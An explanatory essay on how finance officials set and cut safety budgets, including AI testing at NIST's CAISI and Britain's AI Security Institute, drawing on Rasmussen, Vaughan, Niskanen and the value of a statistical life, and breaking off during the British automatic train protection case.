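# How AI safety budgets are set and cut by finance and policy officials

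## How a safety budget is made and where it can be reduced

A safety budget is the money, staff or computing power that an organisation sets aside to find, test for and prevent dangerous failures in a technology. Railways, refineries and space agencies have long paid for such work, and governments and companies now pay for it in artificial intelligence as well. The people who do the work seldom set its budget. Ministers, legislators and budget officials usually set it in government, and executives and finance staff usually set it in companies. Most of them don't know enough to say which tests a rocket booster or an AI model needs, so they rely on advice from the engineers whose work they fund.

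Public argument about safety spending often confuses three sums. The *requirement* is what the responsible engineers say the safety work needs, before anyone reviews the cost. The *estimate* is the forecast cost of meeting that requirement. The *request* is what an agency formally asks for after internal review, and it may be lower than the estimate. So even when a legislature grants the full request, the engineers may get less than they said they needed.

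*Technical authority* is the recognised competence and formal power to decide what a system needs to be safe. A competent engineer without that power can only advise. A budget official with no engineering competence can still change what gets tested, without ruling on a technical question, by setting a budget too small to pay for all the tests.

This division of labour is deliberate. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' requests on the president's behalf and has to compare programmes as different as weather satellites and prisons. OMB's *Overview of the Budget Process* (2025) says its staff analyse proposals "in light of Presidential priorities, program performance, and budget constraints". That list has no separate item for whether a sum is enough to make a system safe, though an official could raise the question under performance. The Congressional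 Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) explains that OMB's examiners each cover a policy area and can question an agency informally or hold hearings. They may know a great deal about what a programme has cost and delivered, but this is different from knowing which failure the next test would catch.

It can also be hard to say where a safety budget begins and ends. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement and standards agency, wants $2.6 million in fiscal 2027 for "life safety projects" in its buildings, according to *NIST Budget Update* by two of its officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). The same construction request includes $5.5 million for elevators and $5.5 million for emergency repairs, some of which presumably prevents accidents too. NIST also houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The money NIST wants for CAISI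 would pay both for tests related to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological threats, and for work to speed the global adoption of American AI. Counting the whole sum as a safety budget overstates the safety work, but no published line separates the two.

### From the laboratory to the president's budget

The US federal fiscal year begins on 1 October and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Work on a budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so agencies are always working on several budgets at once. The calendar that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026 showed NIST with a fiscal 2026 spending plan under review, a 2027 request before Congress, and a 2028 request in preparation.

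If a NIST laboratory wants a larger testing programme in fiscal 2028, its managers have to cost the proposal by the summer of 2026, because NIST sends its request to its parent, the Department of Commerce, which sends a combined request to OMB in September. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development* describes how a proposal moves up through a department, with a review and a chance to appeal at each level. Gates and Szakal describe the purpose of the department's stage as aligning the request with the priorities of the administration and the department. The department can reduce a proposal at this stage, before any official at OMB has seen it.

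OMB usually influences an agency's request before receiving it. Each spring it sends agencies planning guidance, which may include a ceiling. For fiscal 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, OMB told agencies to request no more than the previous year's budget had projected for them, unless OMB directed otherwise. Under such a limit, a laboratory can add a new safety requirement to the request only by taking something else out.

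The formal review runs through October and November. Examiners make recommendations, senior officials revise them, and the director of OMB takes a complete set of proposals to the president. In late November OMB sends every agency its decisions, known as the "passback". The passback gives the approved level of spending, which may differ from the agency's request, and sometimes includes orders to change policy. Agencies then have until some point in December to appeal. The head of the agency makes the appeal and must choose which decisions to contest, weighing one laboratory's testing programme against everything else the department has lost.

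The law requires the president to send the finished budget to Congress by the first Monday in February. Presidents often miss this deadline. The director's message in OMB's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, is dated April 2026.

The amount the laboratory first asked for stays inside the executive branch. OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025) forbids agencies to release the justifications they gave to OMB. Officials who testify before Congress must answer frankly, but they may not disclose what their agency asked OMB for. OMB reasons that a witness typically answers for one or a few programmes, whereas the president answers for all the needs of the government. That is a fair point about budgeting, but the rule also prevents outsiders from seeing the gap between estimate and request. Anyone who wants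 to know whether officials cut safety estimates must rely mostly on the later, public gap between request and law. Some agencies are exceptions because Congress has given them "bypass authority", the right to send their own figures straight to Congress, where members can compare them with the president's. OMB publishes no full list of these agencies.

### What Congress does with the request

Congress need not adopt the president's budget, and its changes can be large. Appropriations subcommittees in the House and Senate take evidence from the agency, and each chamber's committee then amends and approves a bill in a session called a markup. An agency's total is a poor guide to what happens to its scientific work. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $854.0 million for NIST, down from the $1,847.1 million Congress had provided for 2026. The House committee's bill provided $1,299.8 million.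 According to Gates and Szakal's breakdown, almost all of the increase over the president's request came from $175 million for a manufacturing support programme that the president wanted to end and $274.6 million for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. The bill gave NIST's own laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president's $729.2 million and well below the previous year's $843.9 million.

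An authorisation permits a programme to exist and may name a sum, but only an appropriation provides the money. If Congress authorised $50 million a year for AI testing and then appropriated nothing, the programme would have a legal mandate but no money to pay its testers. The Constitution strictly forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* recounts *Reeside v. Walker* (1850), in which a jury had found that the government owed a late contractor about $190,000. His widow sought an order for the Treasury to record the debt, but the Supreme Court refused, partly because Congress had appropriated nothing to pay it.

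An appropriation usually gives an agency a lump sum for many purposes, and Congress then steers money within it through the wording of its directions. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the fiscal 2026 agreement directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI. To comply, NIST must spend at least $55 million on the research and measurement work, but it can spend anything from nothing to $10 million on the expansion. Press accounts often omit this difference and report both amounts as money "for" a programme.

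Before an enacted appropriation reaches the laboratory, OMB apportions it, specifying how much the agency may use in each period or for each programme. The 2026 law also required agencies to send the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days. It barred agencies from cutting any programme that the committees had listed by name unless the committees agreed first. A testing programme with its own line therefore has some protection during the year, while one funded from a general research account depends on the goodwill of its managers. The president can also withhold money for a time or propose that Congress cancel it.

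### When Congress is late

If Congress has not finished its annual spending bills by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running. Congress has needed at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Since fiscal 1998, continuing resolutions have lasted an average of 118 days a year.

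A continuing resolution generally funds a programme at the previous year's rate for the fraction of the year that the resolution covers. Suppose a testing programme had $10 million last year and both chambers intend to give it $16 million this year. A resolution that runs from 1 October to 11 December covers 72 days, so the programme receives 72/365 of $10 million, or about $2.0 million, instead of the $3.2 million it would have received under the intended budget. These resolutions also typically prohibit starting activities that had no funding the year before. Congress can write in exceptions, known as anomalies, and can also lower the rate. The first resolution for fiscal 2012 lowered it by 1.503 per cent across the board.

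The ban on new work probably matters more for AI than for most fields, since a laboratory that tests new AI models has to keep devising new tests. Most evidence on the effects of such delays comes from defence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in *Defense Budget* (2026) that continuing resolutions had delayed the military programmes it examined and raised their costs.

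Fiscal 2027 began under such a resolution, which runs to 11 December 2026. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate had passed none. The Senate committee's chair had released a text for the bill that covers NIST, but the law firm Akin wrote in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) that the committee would almost certainly never mark it up. The Senate markup in NIST's calendar may therefore not take place. If Congress passes a resolution for the whole year, as it did for fiscal 2025, the increases planned for 2027, including the one proposed for CAISI, would not take effect unless Congress wrote in an exception.

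### The British route

Britain makes most of these decisions less often and with fewer participants. Every few years the Treasury holds a Spending Review, in which it agrees with each department a sum, called the settlement, for several years ahead. The department then divides its settlement among the bodies it funds. Parliament approves the money every year but in practice does not change the sums, so Britain has no equivalent of the House committee that restored $175 million to one of NIST's programmes.

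The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its division of research money in October 2025. DSIT (2025) allocates £55.4 billion of the department's £58.5 billion settlement for the four years from April 2026. The Treasury decides the total, and the department decides each body's share. A body that receives less than it hoped for may have lost out at either stage. DSIT published what each body would receive but not what any of them had sought, so outsiders cannot compare the two, as is also the case in Washington.

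Some budget lines change for reasons that have little to do with how anyone judges their merit. The budget for the Met Office, the national weather service, rises from £327 million to £456 million in 2027/28 and falls to £337 million the year after, because the department is contractually required to make a payment on a supercomputer. Safety testing is mostly salaries and computing time, which are rarely covered by a contract of that kind. The budget for the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, is the same in cash terms in all four years.

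A published budget line does not guarantee funding either. DSIT calls its figures a guide and keeps the freedom to move money from programmes that underspend or perform poorly to those that do well. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, can also raise or lower a department's settlement in the annual Budget, before the next review. A British body can still see its planned funding further ahead than an American one, and there are fewer occasions to reopen the figure.

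### Four ways to reduce the sum

In both countries, a safety budget can be reduced in four ways, which differ in how visible the cut is and who ends up choosing what to drop. Suppose a laboratory's engineers estimate that next year's safety testing will cost £10 million: £6 million for staff, £2.5 million for equipment and computing, and £1.5 million as a reserve for problems not yet known.

The simplest way to cut a safety budget is to lower its ceiling. The finance ministry allows £8 million instead of £10 million, and the engineers decide what to cut. The total falls by 20 per cent, but staff have contracts. If the laboratory cannot reduce staff costs within the year, the whole £2 million comes out of the £4 million for equipment, computing and reserve, which is cut by half.

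An efficiency target requires a laboratory to do the same work for a stated percentage less money. At 5 per cent a year, the £10 million falls to £9.5 million, then £9.03 million, then £8.57 million. On paper, the requirement has not changed and the laboratory still meets it. If the engineers can find the savings, no safety work is lost. If they cannot, they will run each test a little less thoroughly, without any record of a decision to do so.

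Removing the reserve reduces the budget to £8.5 million and leaves every planned test in place. Suppose that in four years out of ten, an unexpected fault costs £1.5 million to investigate. The cut looks prudent in the other six years, but in those four, once the fault appears, the laboratory must either leave it uninvestigated or give up about 18 per cent of its planned work.

The last method, freezing the budget in cash while prices rise, requires no decision. A budget in *cash terms* counts the pounds or dollars paid; in *real terms* it allows for inflation. If the £10 million is frozen in cash terms and prices rise by 3 per cent a year, after three years it buys what £9.15 million bought at the start. The general rate of inflation may also be the wrong one to use. If the laboratory's own costs, chiefly specialist salaries and computing, rise by 8 per cent a year, the figure is £7.94 million.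 Frozen lines are common. Manufacturing USA, a network of research institutes to which NIST contributes, stands at $37.0 million in the budgets for fiscal 2025 and 2026, in the president's request for 2027 and in the House bill. At 3 per cent inflation, the 2027 sum would be worth $34.9 million in 2025 dollars. A line can also be frozen while the total budget grows. DSIT's total research budget rises in real terms over the same years in which AISI's line does not change.

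Officials can use these methods one after another. If a laboratory loses its reserve and its remaining £8.5 million is then frozen for three years at 3 per cent inflation, its budget ends up worth £7.78 million in first-year prices. That is 22 per cent below the engineers' estimate, though no one has announced a cut of that size.

### What is in dispute

This arithmetic does not prove that safety suffers. People who have studied such budgets disagree about whether officials cut estimates below what engineers need, and much of the evidence is confidential. Even with full disclosure, a reduced estimate would be hard to judge, because engineers who expect a cut have reason to ask for more than they need, and the lower figure may be accurate.

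They also disagree on whether cuts cause harm. A laboratory may lose a fifth of its budget and drop only tests that would have found nothing. An accident that follows a cut may have had other causes, and well-funded programmes have accidents too.

The remaining disagreement is over who decides what to cut. Suppose two laboratories each receive £8 million for safety work estimated at £10 million. In the first, the chief engineer chooses which tests to drop and can halt a launch if the remaining tests are inadequate. In the second, a finance official removes items from the budget and the chief engineer learns of it afterwards. If the first laboratory is much safer, then people arguing over the size of safety budgets should have been arguing partly about who makes the cuts.

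## The view that finance officials cut safety below what engineers need

Some of the best-known writers on industrial accidents believe that the people who control budgets underfund safety work, and that accidents follow. They do not usually accuse anyone of knowingly trading lives for money. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) drew lessons for the US Forest Service from her long study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. She held senior officials responsible for safety because their decisions about goals, money and staff "trickle down through the organization, affecting how work gets done". She wrote that cuts by Congress and the White House had left NASA with less to spend on hardware, research, testing and personnel. She advised the Forest Service to find the money for its firefighting policy or to fight fewer fires.

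The view is strongest when it explains how competent, well-meaning people could let this happen.

### Three boundaries

The most widely used explanation comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen had worked on industrial safety for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He attributed disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under pressure to cut costs, rather than to a coincidence of separate mistakes.

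His model treats all the ways an organisation could do its work as points in a space enclosed by three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can afford. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up. Beyond the boundary of acceptable performance, the work is no longer safe and an accident may happen.

Managers try to avoid economic failure by asking for lower costs, and staff try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Cheaper work and easier work both tend to involve fewer checks, so both pressures push the organisation towards the safety boundary. Within these boundaries, people vary what they do from day to day, and Rasmussen compared this to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The variation has no direction of its own, but under steady pressure the changes that save money or effort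 tend to last.

Suppose a maintenance crew inspects a valve every week. In a busy month it switches to every two weeks, nothing goes wrong, and the crew finishes on time for once. Two weeks becomes the usual interval, and later the official one. No one has decided to make the plant less safe, but any cut in the next busy month will start from an inspection every two weeks instead of every week.

Safety campaigns push the other way, but in Rasmussen's account they work only for as long as someone keeps them up.

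The drift is hard to notice because hazardous plants have several independent defences against the same accident. If one lapses, the others still hold, so the lapse "has no immediate, visible effect". Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on shortcuts others may have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen traced the capsizing at Zeebrugge to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, harbour design, schedules and the crew's working patterns. Different departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how all the decisions fitted together. An ordinary slip then set off the accident, and he argued that if the crew had avoided it, another slip would very likely have caused an accident later.

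Most of this concerns managers and staff in general. He comes closest to discussing finance officials when he repeats a remark he heard on television from a marine safety official, who feared for safety at sea because banks and investors were increasingly running ships in place of shipping professionals. The remark is weak evidence about financiers, but people now have the same worry about treasuries and AI.

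### How engineers get used to a fault

Vaughan studied the same kind of drift among the space shuttle's engineers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers expected no damage to them in flight. When damage appeared, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle kept returning safely, and each accepted level of damage became the standard for judging the next, so the engineers gradually accepted more. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to treat as normal something the design was never meant to do. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and the regularity reassured the engineers because it matched their predictions.

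Money influenced decisions about the shuttle through what *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) calls the "culture of production", in which engineers and managers alike take compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted. NASA had won approval for the shuttle partly by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, and continued funding depended on keeping to the launch schedule. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle operational, ending the test period. As long as the engineers had figures showing that the joint was safe, they could not interrupt the schedule to find out why it was eroding.

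Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that even on tight budgets, NASA always stopped flights to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It did not find the time or money to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The claim about budgets is therefore more plausible in a narrower form. A shortage of money may rarely stop engineers from repairing a fault they know to be dangerous, but it can stop them from finding out whether a fault is dangerous, which is the purpose of much AI safety testing.

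Senior officials were badly placed to notice how serious the problem was. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. By the time the case reached the top level, it had been cut to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organisation's structure obscured the seriousness of the problem without anyone deciding to hide it. NASA's internal safety staff could not correct this because they could not run their own tests and were funded by the organisation they were checking. Budget officials in the White House and Congress were even further removed from the engineers' discussions.

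Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", and she had expected to find them. The archives convinced her that the accident was a mistake and that no one had broken the rules. The engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s last launch had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings in the years before.

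Officials may not have to refuse engineers' requests for money, because engineers who have worked under tight budgets for years may stop asking for tests they do not expect to get. The stated requirement then shrinks, and a comparison of the engineers' estimate with the final budget would show no cut. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most strongly to the Challenger launch, disliked Vaughan's account of his colleagues. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since he and others did object the night before the launch.

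### Visible savings and invisible accidents

When an official cuts a safety budget, the saving appears in this year's accounts, but no record shows the accidents that safety work prevents, because no one can be sure they would have happened. If the cut does cause an accident, it may happen years later, under another official, and after other people's decisions have also contributed. The official can therefore see the reason to cut more easily than the reason not to.

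A manager on the booster project told Vaughan in a 1992 interview that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. On the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings. That didn't have serious economic consequences." This is one man's recollection six years after the accident, but O-ring erosion, unlike parachute failure, did cost NASA almost nothing until it destroyed the shuttle.

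A run of successes makes the problem worse. NASA hired more safety staff after *Challenger* and later cut them again under budget pressure. According to Vaughan, each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which made the cuts seem reasonable. But one would expect safe flights whether the safety staff were unnecessary or were doing their job.

An official who lowers a budget ceiling may also never learn which test or inspection the engineers gave up. Even the engineers may not know that another team has dropped a defence their own decision depended on to be safe.

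### Ten small cuts

Suppose a laboratory has £10 million a year for safety testing and loses 3 per cent of that budget every year, with each cut taken from what remains, while prices stay the same. It has £9.7 million after one cut, £8.59 million after five and £7.37 million after ten. The first cut, of £300,000, is the largest. Freezing the budget in cash terms for ten years at 3 per cent inflation would reduce its real value by almost as much.

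Suppose the testing becomes inadequate below £8 million, but no one knows this. The eighth cut takes the budget from £8.08 million to £7.84 million. The official who approves it removes about £242,000, less than the first cut did, and has seven years of experience suggesting that such cuts do no harm.

The official may not learn much from the years after the eighth cut either. If inadequate testing raises the chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent a year to 3 per cent, the chance of five years without one falls only from 95 per cent to 86 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at the accident record would most likely conclude that the cuts had been harmless.

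Whether the cuts were a bad bargain depends on what an accident costs. If it costs £500 million, the extra risk adds an expected loss of £10 million a year, far more than the £2.63 million a year the laboratory is saving by the end. If it costs £100 million, the expected loss is £2 million a year, and the cuts save money on average. The example also assumes that the engineers find no savings. If they found enough, the laboratory could lose a quarter of its budget without becoming less safe.

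### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

Rasmussen explains why an organisation under cost pressure should drift towards the safety boundary, but he gives no way to measure how close the organisation is to the boundary or how fast it is approaching. After an accident, one can say the organisation crossed the boundary, and without an accident, that it has not got there yet or that a safety campaign is holding it back. Because the model fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it.

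His own list of cases shows how easily this can happen. He attributes Chernobyl, among other accidents, to cost pressure "in an aggressive, competitive environment", although a Soviet state power station had no commercial rivals. Production targets may well have taken the place of competition there, but if any pressure counts, it is hard to think of an accident that the model could not explain.

Another problem is that Rasmussen drew his evidence from accidents. Almost every organisation is under pressure to save money, and most get through most years without a disaster. The summary of a 1989 World Bank workshop describes "high reliability organizations" that work efficiently and safely close to the boundary. If so, being near the boundary is not enough to cause an accident, and a theory about budgets has to explain why some organisations can stay there safely.

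Rasmussen proposed that engineers find the boundaries and make them visible. In nuclear and chemical plants they can partly do this, because designers base their safety calculations on failure rates for each defence, and operators can check those rates while the plant runs. If the model is right, individual defences should fail these checks more and more often where cost pressure is strong, which someone could test without waiting for a disaster. Rasmussen conceded that identifying the boundaries for less structured work was "still a research issue". AI development probably belongs in that group, since developers have no comparable set of defences with known failure rates.

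He also did not think a wider safety margin would solve the problem by itself. People adapt to a wider margin and use it up, so he thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a large margin from an unknown one. In the example above, restoring the laboratory's £2.63 million might help only temporarily if no one had found out that the threshold was £8 million.

Vaughan has a better answer to the charge of hindsight. She began with the theory that managers had broken safety rules, and picked the three most controversial cases to test it. Thirteen months in, she dropped the theory because she found that NASA's rules had allowed all three. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in order, using engineering charts and other records made before the accident. Those records show the engineers accepting more and more damage. They are weaker evidence of how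 much of this a larger budget would have prevented.

In her 1996 book on *Challenger*, she also warned that NASA's new leaders were "fighting for dollars and making budget cuts", and argued that the same flawed system would produce another accident. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. This is some evidence for her view, but she had given no date and named no part of the shuttle. NASA had already lost one shuttle in 25 flights, so someone who knew nothing about its budget might also have expected another loss eventually. The official investigators agreed with her about the causes, but she had worked on their staff, so their agreement is not independent support.

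Vaughan acknowledges that after *Columbia* people overlooked the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms had prevented, and that researchers know less about organisations that began a similar slide but reversed it. Until someone studies enough organisations that avoided an accident, no one can say how often cutting a safety budget leads to disaster.

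## The view that engineers' estimates need outside control

Many economists who study public spending expect a specialist organisation to ask for more than its work is worth, and they think someone outside it must be able to refuse. Vaughan's work suggests that officials far from the engineering do harm because they cannot see what their cuts will do. The economists think this distance also lets engineers overcharge those officials. This may be especially easy for safety engineers, since few politicians want to be on record as having refused money for safety.

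### A bureau that knows its own costs

The economist William Niskanen gave the worry its best-known form in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. *Bureaucracy and public economics* quotes his definition of a bureau as a non-profit organisation that is funded mainly by an appropriation or grant and whose members may not keep any money left over. People who cannot take a profit may still want a larger budget, because it usually brings more staff and influence. Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau tries to make its budget as large as possible. He also assumed at first that the sponsor (the legislature or ministry that pays) accepts or rejects the bureau's proposal without looking closely at the alternatives. The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013) explains that the sponsor in his model pays one lump sum for the bureau's whole output.

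In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman disputes the theory but describes how a bureau would inflate its budget. The bureau knows what each level of output costs, while the legislature knows only what each level is worth to it. The bureau would therefore find the largest output that costs slightly less than the legislature thinks that output is worth, and exaggerate the cost of anything smaller.

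Suppose a laboratory can run 200 safety tests for £10 million or 400 for £20 million. The most important tests come first, so the legislature values the first 200 at £18 million and all 400 at £20.5 million. The smaller programme is worth £8 million more than it costs, and the larger is worth only £0.5 million more. But the laboratory claims that even 200 tests would cost £19 million, and no outsider can check this, so the legislature buys the larger programme. The laboratory runs all 400 tests and no one steals anything, but the last 200 cost £10 million and are worth £2.5 million.

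Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Conybeare objects in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that this result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, charging the sponsor the full value it places on every unit. To do this, the laboratory in the example has to know what the tests are worth to the legislature and offer them as a package. If the legislature can insist on a price per test, or ask a second laboratory for a bid, the laboratory can no longer charge the full value.

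According to *The sponsor strikes back*, a sponsor can also get a better deal by understating how much it wants the service, either by deceiving the bureau or by publicly committing itself to a lower demand. If the legislature convinces the laboratory that it will never pay more than £12 million, it gets 240 tests at their true cost of £50,000 each. A budget ceiling announced before any request arrives can have this effect. The same tactic would work with a limit of £6 million, but the laboratory then could not afford all of the first 200 tests, which were well worth having.

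NIST's sponsors have several layers of review, but these help only if at least one reviewer can find out what a test really costs.

### Padding and cutting

Even engineers who do not want a larger budget may ask for too much if they expect a cut. Acquisition Talk's *Why managers pad budgets and build empires* (2019) reprints a 1954 explanation by Frederick Mosher, a scholar of public administration. Mosher wrote that an administrator who expects cuts protects himself by raising his estimates to "the maximum that he can reasonably defend", and sometimes further, and can regard this as common sense. He added that some administrators pad their estimates as a favour to their reviewers, who can then announce a cut that does no damage.

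In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described how agencies pad their requests because they expect reviewers to cut them, which reviewers do because they expect the padding. Reviewers cannot check most of the figures, so they rely a good deal on whether they trust the agency.

Suppose two units each need 100 to do their safety work. One pads its request so that it will still have 100 after the cut it expects. The other always asks for 100. The reviewer cannot tell which request is padded and cuts both by the same percentage.

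| Year | Cut the padding unit expects | Its request | Actual cut | Padding unit gets | Honest unit gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 125 | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 20% | 125 | 30% | 87.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 30% | 142.9 | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 30% | 142.9 | 40% | 85.7 | 60 |

In the second year the reviewer has noticed the padding and cuts harder. The padding unit asks for more in the third year, which gives the reviewer a reason to cut harder still. The honest unit does worse than the padding unit every year, so its managers will probably soon start padding too. The reviewer then cannot learn from either request what the work needs.

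The percentages also mislead outsiders. In the second year both units receive 30 per cent less than they requested, but one is 12.5 per cent short of what it needs and the other is 30 per cent short. A journalist who compared requests with final budgets would report the two cuts as equal.

A reviewer can cut the total to the right amount and still divide it wrongly. In the first year the two units together ask for 225 and need 200. If the reviewer cuts both requests by 11.1 per cent, the total is right, but the unit that padded its request receives 111.1 and the honest unit 88.9. Across-the-board cuts therefore move money from honest engineers to dishonest ones. To avoid this, the reviewer has to understand the work well enough to know which request is padded. The case for outside control is therefore stronger than the case for control by people who know only finance.

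Evidence of how often engineers pad their estimates is harder to find than the theory that they do. Another researcher named Friedman interviewed department heads, executives and legislators in fourteen middle-sized Michigan cities. Departments asked for more than they had received the year before, and the executive reduced their requests. Padding would explain this, but a department with honest costs and growing duties would also ask for more.

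### Estimates that are too low

Engineers' estimates are often too low. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, compared forecast and final costs for hundreds of transport projects and found that most had cost more than forecast. Some forecasters sincerely expect things to go better than they do, which is called *optimism bias*. Others, he argues, deliberately keep the figure low so that the project wins approval. Some people suspect NASA of doing this in its early cost forecasts for the space shuttle.

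The British Treasury tells departments to correct for underestimated costs by adding a percentage to early estimates, based on how much similar past projects overran. If those projects typically cost 40 per cent more than forecast, an estimate of £10 million becomes £14 million. Outside control can therefore lead finance officials to raise engineers' estimates.

A low estimate can have serious consequences. Rail Engineer traces part of the downfall of Railtrack, the private company that took over Britain's tracks and signals in the 1990s, to a 1994 study that priced an upgrade of the line between London and Scotland at £1.4 billion. The consultants proposed a new signalling technology that would be working on the whole line by 2004 and was meant to lower running costs and make trains safer.

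Engineers probably overestimate some costs and underestimate others, depending on what they are asking for. A unit that expects to argue over the same salaries every year has reason to pad its request. The promoter of a new test facility has reason to ask for too little, because the project needs approval only once and the promoter may expect that no one will cancel a half-finished building. A reviewer who cuts every request by a fifth does particular damage in the second case. If the facility will cost £14 million and its promoter asks for £10 million, the cut leaves £8 million, little more than half of what it needs.

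### What to pay to prevent a death

Even an accurate estimate is not enough to decide whether the money is worth spending. Most governments that formally assess this use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death. British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality. Economists usually derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose. The figure does not measure what a particular person's life is worth.

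An official can then compare it with the cost of a safety measure:

*cost per death prevented = (cost of the measure − damage and disruption it avoids) ÷ expected deaths prevented*

A measure that costs £50 million, avoids £5 million of damage and is expected to prevent nine deaths has a net cost of £5 million per death prevented. British Rail, the former state railway, included injuries by counting a major injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a two-hundredth.

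The value itself is uncertain. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) cites an early review in which questionnaire-based estimates ran from £50,000 to £8.25 million, in 1987 prices. Governments have to choose a figure within a range like this, and their choice can determine whether a measure passes.

Supporters of the method argue that a limited budget prevents more deaths if officials first fund the measures with the lowest cost per death prevented. The strongest evidence that officials had not been doing this came from the United States. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) used published analyses to compare 587 ways to prevent early death by their cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median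 was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, the money needed to save one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine.

In a later study, Tengs worked with John Graham at Harvard on 185 measures for which they could also estimate national spending. One that she describes in an article for NCPA, an American think tank, was controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. It cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, which works out to $5.4 million per year of life saved. In their 1996 paper, Tengs and Graham concluded that moving the same total spending to the most cost-effective measures could save tens of thousands more lives a year.

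The most serious moral argument for refusing safety engineers' requests is that the same money could save many people elsewhere, who will die if the request is granted. This argument applies only if the official can move the money. A phosphorus company that spends less on filters does not pay for other people's medical care, and in most governments no single official controls both budgets. If the Treasury refuses a safety measure and uses the money to cut taxes, the comparison with better measures is irrelevant.

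British law complicates the calculation further. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, explains that lawyers take the meaning of this phrase from a 1949 Appeal Court case that followed the death of a coal miner. Lord Asquith, one of the judges, said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. An employer must therefore sometimes spend more on a precaution than its benefit is valued at. If gross disproportion began at three times the benefit, and the official value of preventing a death were £1.59 million, a railway would have to spend up to £4.77 million to prevent one. But the courts have set no multiple, and lawyers who are unsure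 tend to advise caution.

Evans thinks the gross disproportion test has outlived its purpose. In 1949 there was no official value for preventing a death, and the miner's widow received £984 in compensation, about £27,000 in 2009 prices. It made sense to demand far more than that from employers. The official value in 2009 was about 60 times that adjusted sum, so he argues that applying gross disproportion on top of it overstates what safety is worth. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have written a different test in 1974 if it had wanted one.

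### The case of automatic train protection

British officials applied these ideas very publicly to automatic train protection (ATP), equipment that continuously monitors a train and brakes it if it is going too fast for the track or signals ahead. ATP is meant to prevent crashes caused by drivers missing red signals.

In December 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Faulty wiring had made a signal show green, and the driver had obeyed it. Sir Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, recommended ATP. StrategicRisk points out that ATP would not have prevented that crash, but Hidden also took into account two more crashes that happened during his inquiry and killed seven people.

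British Rail had decided to introduce ATP a month before Clapham, and planned to take ten years. Hidden wanted it done in five. The transport secretary, Cecil Parkinson, promised the House of Commons that "finance will not stand in the way" of Hidden's recommendations (Hansard, 1989). Four years later the government decided to privatise the railway, and British Rail postponed ATP. British Rail's board told the chief railway inspector that a "tight financial situation" had affected the timetable, according to Riddington and colleagues.

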